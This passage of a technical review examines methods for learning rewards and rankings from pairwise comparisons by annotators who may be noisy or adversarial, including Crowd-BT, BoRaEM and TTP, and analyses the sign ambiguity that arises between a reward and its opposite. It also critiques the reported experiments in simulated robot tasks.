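Jin and colleagues compared the two on simulated rankings of 20 items by nine annotators, three of them more precise than the other six. In one set of tests, a third of each group was adversarial. They scored each ranking by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. With the least precise annotators and the most data, plain Bradley–Terry scored 0.443, meaning it ordered 72% of pairs correctly. The signed-trust model and Crowd-BT both scored 0.852, or 93%.

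The simulated labels came from the signed-trust model, so a tie is a good result for Crowd-BT. The tie makes sense because the items' scores lay between 0 and 1 and no annotator's α exceeded 2.5, so few pairs were obvious enough to distinguish the two formulas. With the most precise annotators, the signed-trust model did slightly better, at 0.973 versus 0.966.

The differences on real data are too small to show which model is better. Jin and colleagues asked 199 people which of two countries had more people. The signed-trust model scored 0.790, Crowd-BT 0.771 and plain Bradley–Terry 0.752. The study used 15 countries, which form only 105 pairs, and the models ordered 94, 93 and 92 of them correctly, respectively.

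Both methods need an initial guess of each annotator's reliability. If the annotators are on average better than random, Chen and colleagues recommend starting with q = 1 for everyone and fitting the scores first. Otherwise, a few questions with known answers can provide the starting values. Jin and colleagues start every α at 1 and prove that their method approaches the true scores at a steady rate if it starts close enough to them.

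A starting point that is too far off can produce the reverse of the true ranking. In one test, a fifth of the comparisons were recorded, and α was set to 5 for the precise group and 0.25 for the rest. With no adversarial annotators, the signed-trust model averaged 0.805 over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.051. When a third of the annotators were adversarial, the average fell to 0.709 and the standard deviation rose to 0.380. About six exactly reversed rankings in 100 runs would produce both of these changes.

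### How BoRaEM alternates between rewards and reliability

The signed-trust model is awkward to fit because α and the rewards multiply each other inside a logistic function. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, found a way to update each of them with a direct formula. Their method, BoRaEM, adds a hidden variable ω to every comparison. Unlike the hidden true answers of Dawid and Skene, ω says nothing about the items or the annotators. It is a mathematical device, called a Pólya–Gamma variable, that rewrites the logistic function as an average of simpler curves:

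σ(η) = ½ ∫ exp(η/2 − ωη²/2) p(ω) dω.

Here η = α_k d, where d is the reward of the item that annotator k chose minus the reward of the other. For a fixed ω, the logarithm of the expression inside the integral is quadratic in η, and quadratic functions are easy to maximize. Each round of BoRaEM has three parts:

1. It replaces each ω with its expected value, κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η), which is 0.25 when η is zero and falls as η moves away from zero in either direction.
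2. It holds the rewards fixed and sets each annotator's reliability to α_k = Σd / (2Σκd²), summed over that annotator's comparisons.
3. It holds the reliabilities fixed and finds the rewards by solving a system of linear equations.

It repeats the second and third parts several times before updating κ.

Suppose that an annotator with a current α of 0.8 has made four choices, and that the current rewards put the chosen item ahead by 2, 1, 1 and −1. The values of d add up to 3, and the formula gives an α of 0.97. If the same annotator had made the four opposite choices, every d would change sign and α would be −0.97, so a single update can take an annotator from mostly trusted to almost fully reversed. Because four labels are weak evidence for either conclusion, BoRaEM adds a constant to the denominator, which pulls the estimate towards zero and reduces it from 0.97 to 0.59. With 40 labels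 in the same proportions, the estimate would be 0.91.

The third part is a weighted least-squares fit. Each comparison has a weight of κα² and a target of 1/(2κα) for the gap between the chosen item and the other. If the annotator is adversarial, the target is negative, which flips the label. The weight is zero for a noisy annotator.

BoRaEM starts with every reliability α at 0.8 and every reward at zero. The published algorithm updates the reliabilities first, but with all rewards equal, that would set every α to zero and training would never start. So the actual code presumably updates the rewards first.

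Doubling every reward and halving every α leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method has to fix the scale. It shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a root mean square of 1. Crowd-BT doesn't have this problem, because nothing multiplies ΔR in its formula.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Shejole and colleagues prove that, within each round, any solution the alternating updates converge to is close to the best one for that round. How close depends on how well one reliability per annotator and one reward per item can fit the round's targets. Standard results for EM then imply that the fit to the labels improves with every round until it levels off, possibly short of the best overall fit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned rewards are the true ones.

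Its assumptions are also very restrictive. Every reward must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so two rewards can differ by at most 0.2. At that difference, even a fully reliable annotator would choose the better item only 55% of the time. BoRaEM's own rescaling puts the rewards well outside this range.

The theorem also assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, so an annotator can judge at most K − 1 different pairs among K items. But it requires the total number of comparisons to be far larger than the number of annotators multiplied by the number of items. The larger of the paper's two real data sets has only 250,249 comparisons, while that product is 37 million. Annotators could meet both conditions only by judging the same few pairs repeatedly. That almost never happens when the program draws pairs at random, as the proof assumes, so the case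 for BoRaEM depends on its experiments.

### Small gains on screened data, larger ones with bad annotators

In the larger data set, 4,091 people judged which of two photographed faces was older, and the researchers compared the ranking from these judgments with the actual ages of the people photographed. In the smaller one, which Chen and colleagues collected, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the final ranking puts in the right order.

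| Method | Face age | Reading difficulty | Running time on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| Signed-trust model of Jin and colleagues | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

On the face data set, learning each annotator's reliability added at most 0.2 percentage points. Its organisers had already removed people who failed on pairs with a large age difference, so there can't have been many adversarial annotators left. Some people also look older than they are, and no weighting of annotators can correct a mistake that nearly all annotators make.

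On the reading passages, which had no documented screening, the gain was about 2 points and Crowd-BT did best. Jin and colleagues had found the signed-trust model slightly ahead on a version of the same data, but they reported each method's best result over several settings, and the ranking of the methods changed with the setting. BoRaEM uses the same formula for the labels as the model of Jin and colleagues and has almost the same accuracy, so its main advantage is speed.

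The differences became much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial annotators to the face data. Some of these answered at random, some always favoured the same side, and others gave reversed answers. At most, there were 80% as many artificial annotators as original ones, or 44.4% of the enlarged pool. The signed-trust methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while the performance of plain Bradley–Terry dropped substantially. The information count from uniform weighting would predict this drop. If 44.4% of annotators reverse their labels and the rest are reliable, equal weighting keeps only about 1% of the information in labels on close pairs.

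These tests don't show that BoRaEM can find the right direction of the ranking by itself. Shejole and colleagues report that it performs identically whether every annotator's α starts at a positive value or the corresponding negative one. A negative start should lead to the reversed ranking, which fits the labels equally well but would put only 21% of the face pairs in the right order. Presumably, a step that the paper doesn't describe flips the ranking back.

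Learning a number for every annotator can also hurt performance when labels are scarce. In simulations without adversarial annotators, plain Bradley–Terry outperformed BoRaEM when 500 annotators had made only a few comparisons each. Jin and colleagues found a similar effect with nine equally precise annotators and few comparisons, where plain Bradley–Terry scored 0.820 and their model scored 0.807.

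### From ranking items to training agents

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, brought learned reliability into reinforcement learning. Their annotators watched an agent play a small version of Pac-Man and marked individual actions as right or wrong. Each annotator had a consistency C, the probability of giving the correct mark. If an annotator marked an action "right" one more time than "wrong", the odds of that action were multiplied by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8 and one quarter when C is 0.2.

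The program estimated C with a version of EM in which the hidden quantity was whether an action was the best one available. If an annotator has marked an action right twice and wrong eight times, and the program assigns a 90% probability to that action being the best, its estimate of C from this action is (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8)/10 = 0.26. The program averaged such estimates over the situations the agent encountered, giving more weight to those with more feedback.

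With eight simulated annotators whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all the estimates approached the true values. An annotator with a C of 0.2 was as useful as one with 0.8, whereas fixing C at 0.8 for an annotator with a different true value could severely harm learning. However, the agent also received the game's own rewards, which gave it independent evidence about which actions were good and therefore whose marks to reverse. An agent that learns only from preferences has no such evidence. The method also keeps separate counts for every action in every situation, so it doesn't extend directly to a robot with continuous movements.

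Yamagata and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, moved to pairwise comparisons of actions. They estimated the actions' values together with each annotator's rationality, then used the values as rewards for an agent. The method needs no questions with known answers, but it recovers only the ratios between annotators' rationalities, because doubling the rewards and halving every α leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged.

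TTP keeps the signed-trust formula and replaces the list of scores with a neural reward model. In the face data, each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons, so its score had to fit many people's judgements. A robot's trajectories are mostly new, and many appear in only one comparison. If every trajectory had its own free score, the model could fit any label by moving two scores apart. It would then be impossible to tell from the labels who was reliable, because a positive or a negative α would fit each annotator's labels equally well.

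A reward network gives similar trajectories similar rewards, so annotators' labels can be checked against each other even if they have never judged the same pair. If the network learns from three annotators' labels that walking upright is good, it can predict how a fourth should rank two clips that only the fourth has seen. If the fourth's labels consistently contradict these predictions, that is evidence that the fourth's α is negative. Hosseini and colleagues rely on this when they give each annotator a separate set of pairs. The network can also score behaviour that nobody has compared, and an agent needs those scores to learn.

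In exchange, the method loses BoRaEM's direct formulas. It has to adjust the rewards and the trust parameters by gradient descent while the pairs to compare keep changing with the agent's behaviour. Its advantage over a list of scores depends on the network not memorising individual labels. If the network memorises an adversarial annotator's labels, it has in effect scored each of those trajectories independently, as in a list of scores, and the annotator will look reliable.

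## Can the learner tell the true reward from its exact opposite?

A shared reward model shows which annotators agree with one another, but not which are right. Suppose three annotators consistently rank walking above stumbling and a fourth does the opposite. The robot should walk if the three are reliable and the fourth is adversarial, but stumble if only the fourth is reliable. Both explanations fit the labels equally well. A learner that can flip labels therefore always has two candidate rewards, each the reverse of the other, and needs information besides the labels to choose between them.

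### Why more labels don't help

In the signed-trust model, the probability of a label depends only on the product α_k ΔR. Reversing the sign of both factors leaves the product unchanged, so the reward R with trust parameters α_k predicts exactly the same labels as −R with −α_k. Take trajectories A and B, with A better by 1.2, and two annotators, one reliable and one adversarial:

| | Reward gap, A minus B | Reliable annotator: trust | Chance of choosing A | Adversarial annotator: trust | Chance of choosing A |
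|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.2 | 1 | 77% | −1 | 23% |
| Opposite reward | −1.2 | −1 | 77% | 1 | 23% |

The correctness-channel model has the same symmetry. Replacing ΔR with −ΔR and q_k with 1 − q_k swaps the two terms in q_k σ(ΔR) + (1 − q_k) σ(−ΔR) and leaves their sum unchanged.

The two solutions give every label the same probability, so they have the same loss on any set of labels, including labels held back for testing. More labels from the same annotators can't distinguish them, and neither can labels from new annotators of unknown reliability. The trust parameters also split the annotators just as clearly under the wrong reward, but with the roles swapped, so the training curves don't show the mistake. But an agent that maximises −R will seek the behaviour with the lowest true reward.

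Plain Bradley–Terry avoids the problem by setting every α to 1, which assumes that annotators are right on the whole. Allowing only positive values of α would also avoid it, but would prevent the learner from flipping anyone's labels.

### What the labels do determine

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, apart from this reversal, the labels can pin down both the reward and the trust parameters. Their theorem has two conditions, each of which describes a network of links:

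- **Connected trajectories.** Link two trajectories if an annotator with nonzero trust has compared them. A chain of links must join every trajectory to every other.
- **Connected annotators.** Link two annotators if they have both labelled the same pair, and the two trajectories in it have different rewards. A chain of links must join all annotators with nonzero trust.

Suppose that these conditions hold and that (R, α) and (R′, α′) give the same probability for every observed comparison. Then there are constants a ≠ 0 and b such that R′ = aR + b and α′_k = α_k/a for every annotator. The proof takes three steps:

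1. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so equal probabilities mean equal products, α_k ΔR = α′_k ΔR′. On all the pairs that annotator k labelled, the new gap is therefore a fixed multiple of the old one, ΔR′ = a_k ΔR, with a_k = α_k/α′_k.
2. If annotators k and l both labelled a pair with a nonzero gap, then a_k ΔR and a_l ΔR both equal ΔR′, so a_k = a_l. Following the chain of annotators gives a single multiple, a, for everyone.
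3. The difference in reward between any two trajectories is the sum of the gaps along a chain that joins them. Every gap in the chain is multiplied by a, so the whole difference is too. This leaves only a constant, b, that is the same for all trajectories.

The constant b doesn't affect any comparison. TTP restricts a by normalising trust. It passes each α_k through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then divides by the largest magnitude in the pool, so at least one annotator has a trust of exactly 1 or −1. Multiplying every trust parameter by the same constant preserves this normalisation only if the constant is 1 or −1, so a can only be 1, which gives the true reward, or −1, which gives its opposite.

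The theorem assumes exact label probabilities, which an annotator's labels would reveal only if the annotator judged each pair many times. It therefore doesn't show how many labels a learner needs. It also doesn't apply to TTP, where no two annotators judge the same pair, so the second condition fails.

When annotators share no pairs, there can be more than two solutions. Suppose annotator 1 compares only A with B, annotator 2 compares only B with C, and each trajectory has its own free score. The learner can reverse both annotator 2's trust and the gap between B and C without changing any prediction. It can independently do the same for annotator 1 and the gap between A and B, so four rankings fit the labels. Four annotators linked in this way would allow sixteen.

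A shared reward model can rule out most of these. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, speed and uprightness. Annotator 1's labels fit the weights (2, 1), and annotator 2's labels, on different pairs, fit (−2, −1). Since there is only one reward, the two annotators must have trust parameters of opposite sign. This works whenever each annotator's pairs vary enough in every feature to determine the weights, and with a model this simple, the annotators then don't have to share pairs. The labels still don't determine whether the true weights are (2, 1) or (−2, −1).

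A neural network is less constrained. It could reward speed when the robot is upright and penalise it when the robot is on the ground. If one annotator judged only walking and another only getting up, the network could learn a reversed reward for either set of clips without contradicting the other annotator's labels. So how much one annotator's labels reveal about another's depends on the network and on the similarity of the behaviours they judge. Hosseini and colleagues describe the shared network as a mechanism that helps training, and claim no identifiability result for it. Even when the network links the annotators perfectly, the overall sign of the reward remains undetermined, because flipping the signs of the weights in the last layer turns R into −R.

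### How a zero start turns the first step into a vote

TTP settles the sign through its starting point. Every α_k starts at 0.01, which normalisation turns into 1, so the learner initially trusts everyone equally. The last layer of the reward network starts at zero, so every trajectory has a reward of zero and the model predicts 50% for every comparison. (If all the layers started at zero, the network couldn't learn.)

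From this position, each label pulls the reward gap towards the reported answer with the same strength, ½. On a pair with a true gap of 1.2, a reliable annotator's average pull is 0.77 × ½ − 0.23 × ½ = 0.27 in the right direction. An adversarial annotator's average pull is equally strong in the wrong direction, and a noisy annotator's is zero. These average pulls add up to 0.54 towards the true reward in a 3R1A pool and 0.54 towards its opposite in a 1R3A pool.

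Trust doesn't change in this first step because the gradient of the loss with respect to α_k is the sum of [σ(α_k ΔR) − y] ΔR over the annotator's labels, and every ΔR is still zero. Once the reward has a direction, annotators who agree with it gain trust and those who oppose it lose trust. Trust starts so close to zero, at 0.01, that an opposing annotator's trust soon turns negative, and their labels then reinforce the direction the majority chose.

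Hosseini and colleagues say this requires a reliable majority, meaning more reliable annotators than adversarial ones. Counting annotators is enough if everyone gives the same number of labels and is equally consistent, as in most of their tests. Otherwise, the outcome should depend on total pull. An annotator who gives three times as many labels has three times the pull. Two weakly reliable annotators with β = 0.25 have a combined pull of only 0.15 at a gap of 1.2, so a single adversarial annotator with β = −1 would outweigh them.

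The vote also needs enough labels. Suppose one annotator in ten is reliable, the other nine are noisy, and true gaps are typically about 1.4. The total pull then points towards the true reward more than 99% of the time if each annotator gives 256 labels, but only about 77% of the time if each gives 20. In the robot training loop, labels arrive in rounds, and only the first round counts in the vote. If the vote goes the wrong way by chance, later labels may not correct it, because the true reward and its opposite fit them equally well.

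### Testing the vote

Hosseini and colleagues tested this part of the method on 500 artificial trajectories, without a robot or an agent. Each trajectory had 50 steps, with 16 random features per step. Its true reward was the sum of tanh(θ*·s) over its steps, where s is the list of features at a step and θ* is a list of 16 weights. Each annotator labelled 256 pairs from a separate block of trajectories, so no two annotators saw the same trajectory. They gave the learner the formula but not the weights or the annotators' types. A run succeeded if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

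With a zero start, all 200 runs of 3R1N and all 200 runs of 3R1A succeeded. In 3R1A, the average trust was 0.84 for the reliable annotators and −0.84 for the adversarial one. In 3R1N, it was 0.88 for the reliable annotators and about zero for the noisy one. None of the 200 runs of 1R3A succeeded. The learner followed the three adversarial annotators and flipped the labels of the reliable one.

A large random start, with initial reward gaps of about 1.4, gave very different results. Only 18% of runs succeeded for 3R1N and 36% for 3R1A, but 62.5% did for 1R3A. A further set of runs, again 200 for each combination, varied the size of the initial gaps:

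| Typical initial gap | 3R1N | 3R1A | 2R1A1N | 1R3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 98.5% | 92% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 13% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 16% | 28.5% | 81.5% |

An ordinary neural network starts with gaps of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 over 50 steps. With gaps of that size, the vote still works at least 92% of the time in pools with a reliable majority. Starting at exactly zero is therefore an easy precaution that matters most when the vote is close. The pattern held for trajectories of 10 to 200 steps, as long as the reward's learning rate was lower for longer trajectories.

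Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failures to the arbitrary direction of a large random reward. Annotators who happen to agree with it gain trust, and training then locks that direction in. This could explain a success rate of about half, but not one of 18% or zero.

Overshooting probably explains the rest. A random initial reward is mostly unrelated to anyone's labels, so at first every annotator looks noisy and training pushes every α towards zero. Each α starts only 0.01 above zero, and dividing by the largest trust value makes its gradient a hundred times larger. With four annotators, the published learning rate of 0.005 and initial gaps of 1.4, the first update should lower each α by about 0.045, to roughly −0.035. The learner then flips everyone's labels, so it learns the opposite reward if most annotators are reliable and the true one if most are adversarial. With initial gaps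 of 0.5, the first update is only about 0.007, and trust stays positive. The success rates collapse between these two scales, as expected if overshooting is the cause. In that case, a lower learning rate for trust should prevent many of the failures, but the published tests didn't vary that rate. TTP's algorithm includes an optional cap on how far an annotator's normalised trust can move in one step, which might have the same effect.

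Another test covered all 66 ways of dividing ten annotators into reliable, noisy and adversarial ones, with 100 runs for each. With a zero start, the learner found the true reward in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. It succeeded about half the time when the numbers were equal, and found the opposite reward when there were more adversarial annotators than reliable ones. Noisy annotators hardly changed this threshold, though a large share of them made the results less certain near a tie. Two reliable annotators can therefore be enough in a pool of ten if only one of the others is adversarial.

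With ten annotators, a large random start succeeded in 57% of runs with a reliable majority, and no mixture of annotators reached 90%. Overshooting would also explain why these results are better than those with four annotators. Each of the ten supplies a smaller share of the labels in a training step, so the first update lowers each α by only about 0.018.

These tests isolate the choice of sign well, but they make the rest of the problem easy. The learner has the right formula and fits only 16 weights to about 1,000 labels or more, so it can't memorise an adversarial annotator's answers as a neural network might.

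### How crowd-ranking methods choose a direction

The older methods for ranking a fixed list of items involve the same choice and mostly handle it the same way. Jin and colleagues start with equal scores for all items and an α of 1 for every annotator, which is in effect TTP's zero start. They acknowledge that this assumes most annotators are trustworthy. They also suggest starting from the ranking that a simpler algorithm produces, but that algorithm gives all annotators equal weight, so it also relies on a trustworthy majority. Crowd-BT can start from the same assumption or use questions with known answers.

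Shejole and colleagues count Crowd-BT's use of known answers as a drawback and present BoRaEM as a method that doesn't need them. In their simulations, they drew each annotator's reliability evenly from −1 to 1, so adversarial annotators should have outweighed reliable ones in about half of the crowds. A method that starts by trusting everyone would then return a reversed ranking about half the time, and its average score would be near zero. Yet BoRaEM's average over ten simulated crowds stayed high, as did the averages of Crowd-BT and the signed-trust model of Jin and colleagues. The chance that reliable annotators outweighed adversarial ones in all ten crowds is about 1 in 1,000. The undescribed step that seems to correct reversed rankings therefore probably uses the true order. If so, the scores measure how well the methods order items when the direction of the ranking is already known.

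BoRaEM uses a constant to shrink its reliability estimates towards zero, which favours neither the true reward nor its opposite. Shrinking them towards a positive value would break this symmetry, but only by assuming that most annotators are reliable.

Some methods can handle adversarial annotators who do more than reverse their answers. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows almost half of the annotators to behave in any way, including colluding perfectly, as long as the others make mistakes independently, each at their own fixed rate. An efficient algorithm can then estimate the annotators' error rates more accurately as the data grow. For yes-or-no questions, however, swapping all the true answers and replacing every error rate with its complement leaves the predictions unchanged, so telling the true answers from their opposites still requires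 assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that can in principle tolerate an adversarial majority. It looks for annotators who depart from Dawid and Skene's model of fixed error rates. An annotator who reverses every answer fits that model perfectly, with a very high error rate, so this kind of detection doesn't distinguish the true reward from its opposite.

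### Trusted labels as an anchor

When reliable annotators are in the minority, the learner needs some outside information. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain why in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. An equally large group of adversaries can imitate the reliable annotators, with the same consistency and the same pattern of small mistakes, but with the items shuffled, for example into reverse order. The learner then can't tell from the ratings which group is reliable.

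Their solution is for the person running the project, the manager, to rate a few items too. The annotators rate items on a scale from 0 to 1, and the goal is to find the best ones. Reliable annotators need only rank items roughly as the manager would, while the rest may collude. The method has two stages:

1. An algorithm estimates which items each annotator would place at the top, including items that the annotator hasn't rated. It limits how many different patterns of opinion there can be, so that annotators with similar opinions support one another's estimates even if they rated different items.
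2. The manager rates a random sample of items. The algorithm finds the annotators whose estimated choices best match these ratings and averages their choices.

If a quarter of the annotators are reliable, there can be at most four separate groups of that size, and the manager only needs enough ratings to pick out the right one. That number doesn't grow as annotators are added, and is roughly proportional to 1/(gε²), where g is the share of items to select and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality. According to the theorem, halving the reliable share multiplies the number of ratings each annotator must give by eight, although Steinhardt and colleagues think this number could probably be lower. The method discards the adversarial groups, whereas a signed trust parameter would let the learner reverse their labels and use them.

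Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, turn the idea into a general theory. A list-decodable learner returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate, even if most of the data are bad. In the semi-verified version, the learner also has a few data points known to be genuine and uses them to choose from the list. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified points roughly proportional to log m. But the verified points can't improve the candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the answers chosen from them were inaccurate too.

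The signed-trust model leaves only two candidate rewards, R and −R. If a trusted annotator is reliable in the usual sense (β = 1), a single label on a pair with a true reward gap of 5 picks the right sign 99.3% of the time. On pairs with a gap of 1.2, a majority of 15 trusted labels is right about 99% of the time. This takes much less work than testing every annotator. Testing one annotator on questions with known answers would also be enough, since the shared reward then determines the sign of everyone else's trust. Both methods assume that the learner has found the right reward apart from its sign.

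It's safer to use trusted labels as a separate check than to add them to the training data. In training, 15 trusted labels would have little influence on a first vote that included hundreds of adversarial ones, and the model could settle on the opposite reward and stay there. This could happen even with the trusted annotator's α held at 1, which would break the symmetry in principle because −R would then fit that annotator's labels badly. With a separate check, we can reverse the signs of R and every α if R mostly contradicts the trusted labels. The check should come soon after the first round of labels, before the agent fills its stored experience with the wrong behaviour. For a walking robot, watching the agent might be enough to tell whether the reward is reversed.

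Hosseini and colleagues leave such anchors to future work. Another possible anchor is a starting reward model that is roughly right, perhaps from training on demonstrations. Suppose it orders 60% of pairs correctly, and a reliable annotator is right on 77%. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 55% of pairs, and 256 labels are enough to give that annotator's trust the correct sign about 96% of the time. The learner would have to hold the reward fixed while making these first trust estimates, or an adversarial majority could pull the reward the wrong way.

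A starting model that contains no information about the task could do harm. RIME's warm start, for example, gives the reward a direction before any annotator has expressed a preference, so combining it with TTP could cause the same failures as a large random start.

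## Does learned trust produce better behaviour than equal weighting?

In simulated robot tasks, agents did much better with TTP than with uniform weighting when one annotator in four was adversarial, and somewhat better when that annotator was noisy. Hosseini and colleagues built TTP into PEBBLE and changed only how the reward model learns from labels. They used two pools of four simulated annotators, one with an adversarial annotator (3R1A) and one with a noisy annotator (3R1N), and gave each annotator separate pairs to label. The comparison included PEBBLE itself, the filtering method RIME, the blending method MCP, and a soft actor-critic agent that received the true reward. Each result averages ten runs with different random seeds.

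### One adversarial annotator in four

The clearest difference came on Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to push an object into a target area. With the 3R1A pool, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the agent with the true reward. RIME's success rate was roughly half of TTP's, while PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero.

Those low scores don't seem to come from badly run baselines. Cheng and colleagues had tested PEBBLE and RIME on the same task with 10,000 to 20,000 labels, randomly flipped at five error rates up to 30%. PEBBLE succeeded 19% of the time on average and RIME 52%. Those averages include lower error rates, so PEBBLE could plausibly fail almost completely at 25%.

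Ten runs are enough to distinguish TTP from PEBBLE here, but barely enough to distinguish it from RIME. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, RIME's success rate on Sweep-Into had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, which suggests that many runs either mastered the task or failed completely. If that also happened here, TTP succeeded in eight or nine runs out of ten, RIME in about four and PEBBLE in none. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between TTP and RIME perhaps one time in ten, but would almost never produce one as large as the gap between TTP and PEBBLE.

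On Cheetah-Run, where a simulated two-legged animal has to run as fast as it can, TTP scored about 800 out of 1,000, and no other preference-based method scored above 570. Cheng and colleagues found that PEBBLE and RIME scored almost the same on this task, averaging 605 and 602, so discarding suspicious labels didn't help there. TTP's advantage suggests that it either recognises bad labels much more reliably than RIME or benefits from reversing them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because it doesn't include a version of TTP that sets an adversarial annotator's trust to zero instead of letting it go negative.

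In the third task, Door-Open, the arm has to grasp and turn a door handle. With an adversarial annotator in the pool, TTP kept a high success rate, while PEBBLE's dropped sharply.

The learned trust parameters had the expected signs, positive for the three reliable annotators and negative for the adversarial one. On Sweep-Into, they separated early in training and stayed apart. This supports the idea that TTP performs better because it flips the right labels, but a more direct test would fix every trust parameter at its correct value from the start. That test would also show how much performance TTP loses while it is still learning the parameters.

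Without such a test, it's hard to say why TTP fell 15 percentage points short of the agent with the true reward on Sweep-Into. Mistaken trust may be the cause, but learning from preferences can fail even when every label is correct. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE succeeded only 37% of the time on a nail-hammering task with error-free labels.

### One noisy annotator in four

TTP's lead was smaller in the 3R1N pool. On Sweep-Into, all the methods improved, and RIME matched TTP for much of training before TTP moved slightly ahead. Both did clearly better than PEBBLE and MCP. TTP also performed well on Door-Open, where it again gave the noisy annotator a trust close to zero. On Cheetah-Run, the noisy annotator's trust parameter stayed within a few hundredths of zero, while the reliable annotators' parameters rose towards 0.6.

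The information count predicts a smaller lead in the noisy pool, 3R1N. On close pairs, ignoring the noisy annotator increases the information in the labels by only a third over uniform weighting, whereas flipping the adversarial annotator's labels in 3R1A quadruples the information. A method that can only ignore annotators would therefore get most of the available benefit in the noisy pool, and RIME's results there are consistent with this.

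### Two versions of the results

Descriptions of the baselines differ between versions of the paper. In the first version, RIME and MCP both outperform PEBBLE on Sweep-Into with an adversarial annotator, and TTP comes close to the agent with the true reward. In the November 2026 version, MCP and PEBBLE both stay near zero, and TTP falls about 15 percentage points short of the agent with the true reward. TTP outperforms the other preference-based methods in both versions, but the size of its advantage over MCP is uncertain.

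Neither RIME nor MCP uses the annotators' identities, so the comparison shows that knowing who gave each label helps, but it doesn't show that TTP is the best way to use that knowledge. A simpler method might train on all labels equally for one round, measure how often each annotator agrees with the learned reward, and reverse the labels of anyone who mostly disagrees. With three reliable annotators out of four, this could work quite well, and it would be a more demanding baseline than PEBBLE.

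The later version compares TTP with PEBBLE, RIME and MCP on three tasks, although its introduction says that TTP outperforms them on four. The experiments on the fourth, Walker-Walk, include only TTP, with different pools and numbers of labels.

### Can an adversarial annotator be better than a noisy one?

In Walker-Walk, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and the maximum score is again 1,000. Hosseini and colleagues used five annotators and, across the two versions of the paper, between 500 and 10,000 labels. In one comparison at 500 labels, TTP scored 533 with a pool that included an adversarial annotator and 263 when a noisy annotator replaced the adversarial one. The learner can make the adversarial annotator's labels useful by reversing them, but it has no way to make the noisy annotator's labels useful.

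This result has weak support. The pool with the extra adversarial annotator did better in three of four matched comparisons, by 98 points on average, but each score is an average of only five runs. Without the comparison quoted above, the average advantage is about 41 points. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, scores on this task typically varied by around 150 points from run to run when some labels were wrong. With that much variation, the average of 98 would have a standard error of about 50.

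The first version of the paper reported the opposite pattern at 500 labels. Its pools allow the same kind of comparison, with four annotators held constant while the fifth is either noisy or adversarial:

| Other four annotators | Fifth noisy, 500 labels | Fifth adversarial, 500 labels | Fifth noisy, 5,000 labels | Fifth adversarial, 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable | 853 | 660 | 931 | 948 |
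| Three reliable, one noisy | 454 | 210 | 872 | 921 |
| Three reliable, one adversarial | 210 | 65 | 921 | 945 |
| Two reliable, two noisy | 381 | 197 | 314 | 829 |

At 500 labels, the adversarial annotator was worse in all four comparisons, by 192 points on average. At 5,000 labels it was better in all four, though by less than 50 points in three of them.

Changes to the method might explain some of the difference between versions. The later version starts with every reward at zero instead of with a random reward model. But in the tests without a robot, a random start of ordinary size did little harm when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, so this change seems too small to explain the whole reversal.

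In principle, replacing a noisy annotator with an adversarial one has two opposing effects. Suppose two annotators are reliable and three are noisy. If one noisy annotator becomes adversarial, the share of usable labels rises from 40% to 60%, but the initial vote on the direction of the reward becomes closer. Cheng and colleagues collected 500 labels on this task in rounds of 50, which would give each of five annotators ten labels in the first round. If the true reward gaps are about 1.2 and we treat the vote as a choice between the true reward and its opposite, the vote picks the true reward about 95% of the time with three noisy annotators and about 80% of the time with two noisy and one adversarial. With four reliable annotators, the vote is right more than 99% of the time whether the fifth is noisy or adversarial, so the extra usable labels from an adversarial annotator should help with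 almost no drawback.

More labels don't help when most of them are wrong. With two reliable and three adversarial annotators, the first version's score fell from 36 at 500 labels to 14 at 10,000, as we would expect if the agent were learning the opposite reward.

With two reliable annotators, two noisy ones and one adversarial one, the score rose to 829 at 5,000 labels and then fell to 66 at 10,000, which is harder to explain. Hosseini and colleagues suggested that early mistakes in the reward model had misdirected data collection. That could happen in a single run, but an average over ten runs could fall this far only if nearly all of them failed at the larger budget. Larger rounds of labels should make the initial vote more reliable, so the drop may reflect instability in that version of the method more than the value of extra labels.

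### Why the confidence weights matter

TTP multiplies each reward gap by the annotator's trust, but it also weights the annotator's contribution to the reward model's loss. The confidence weight for annotator k among K annotators is

w_k = K |tanh α_k| / Σ_j |tanh α_j|.

TTP holds these weights fixed when it updates the reward model. It updates the trust parameters through a separate part of the loss, which holds the reward gaps fixed. Both updates happen in the same training step.

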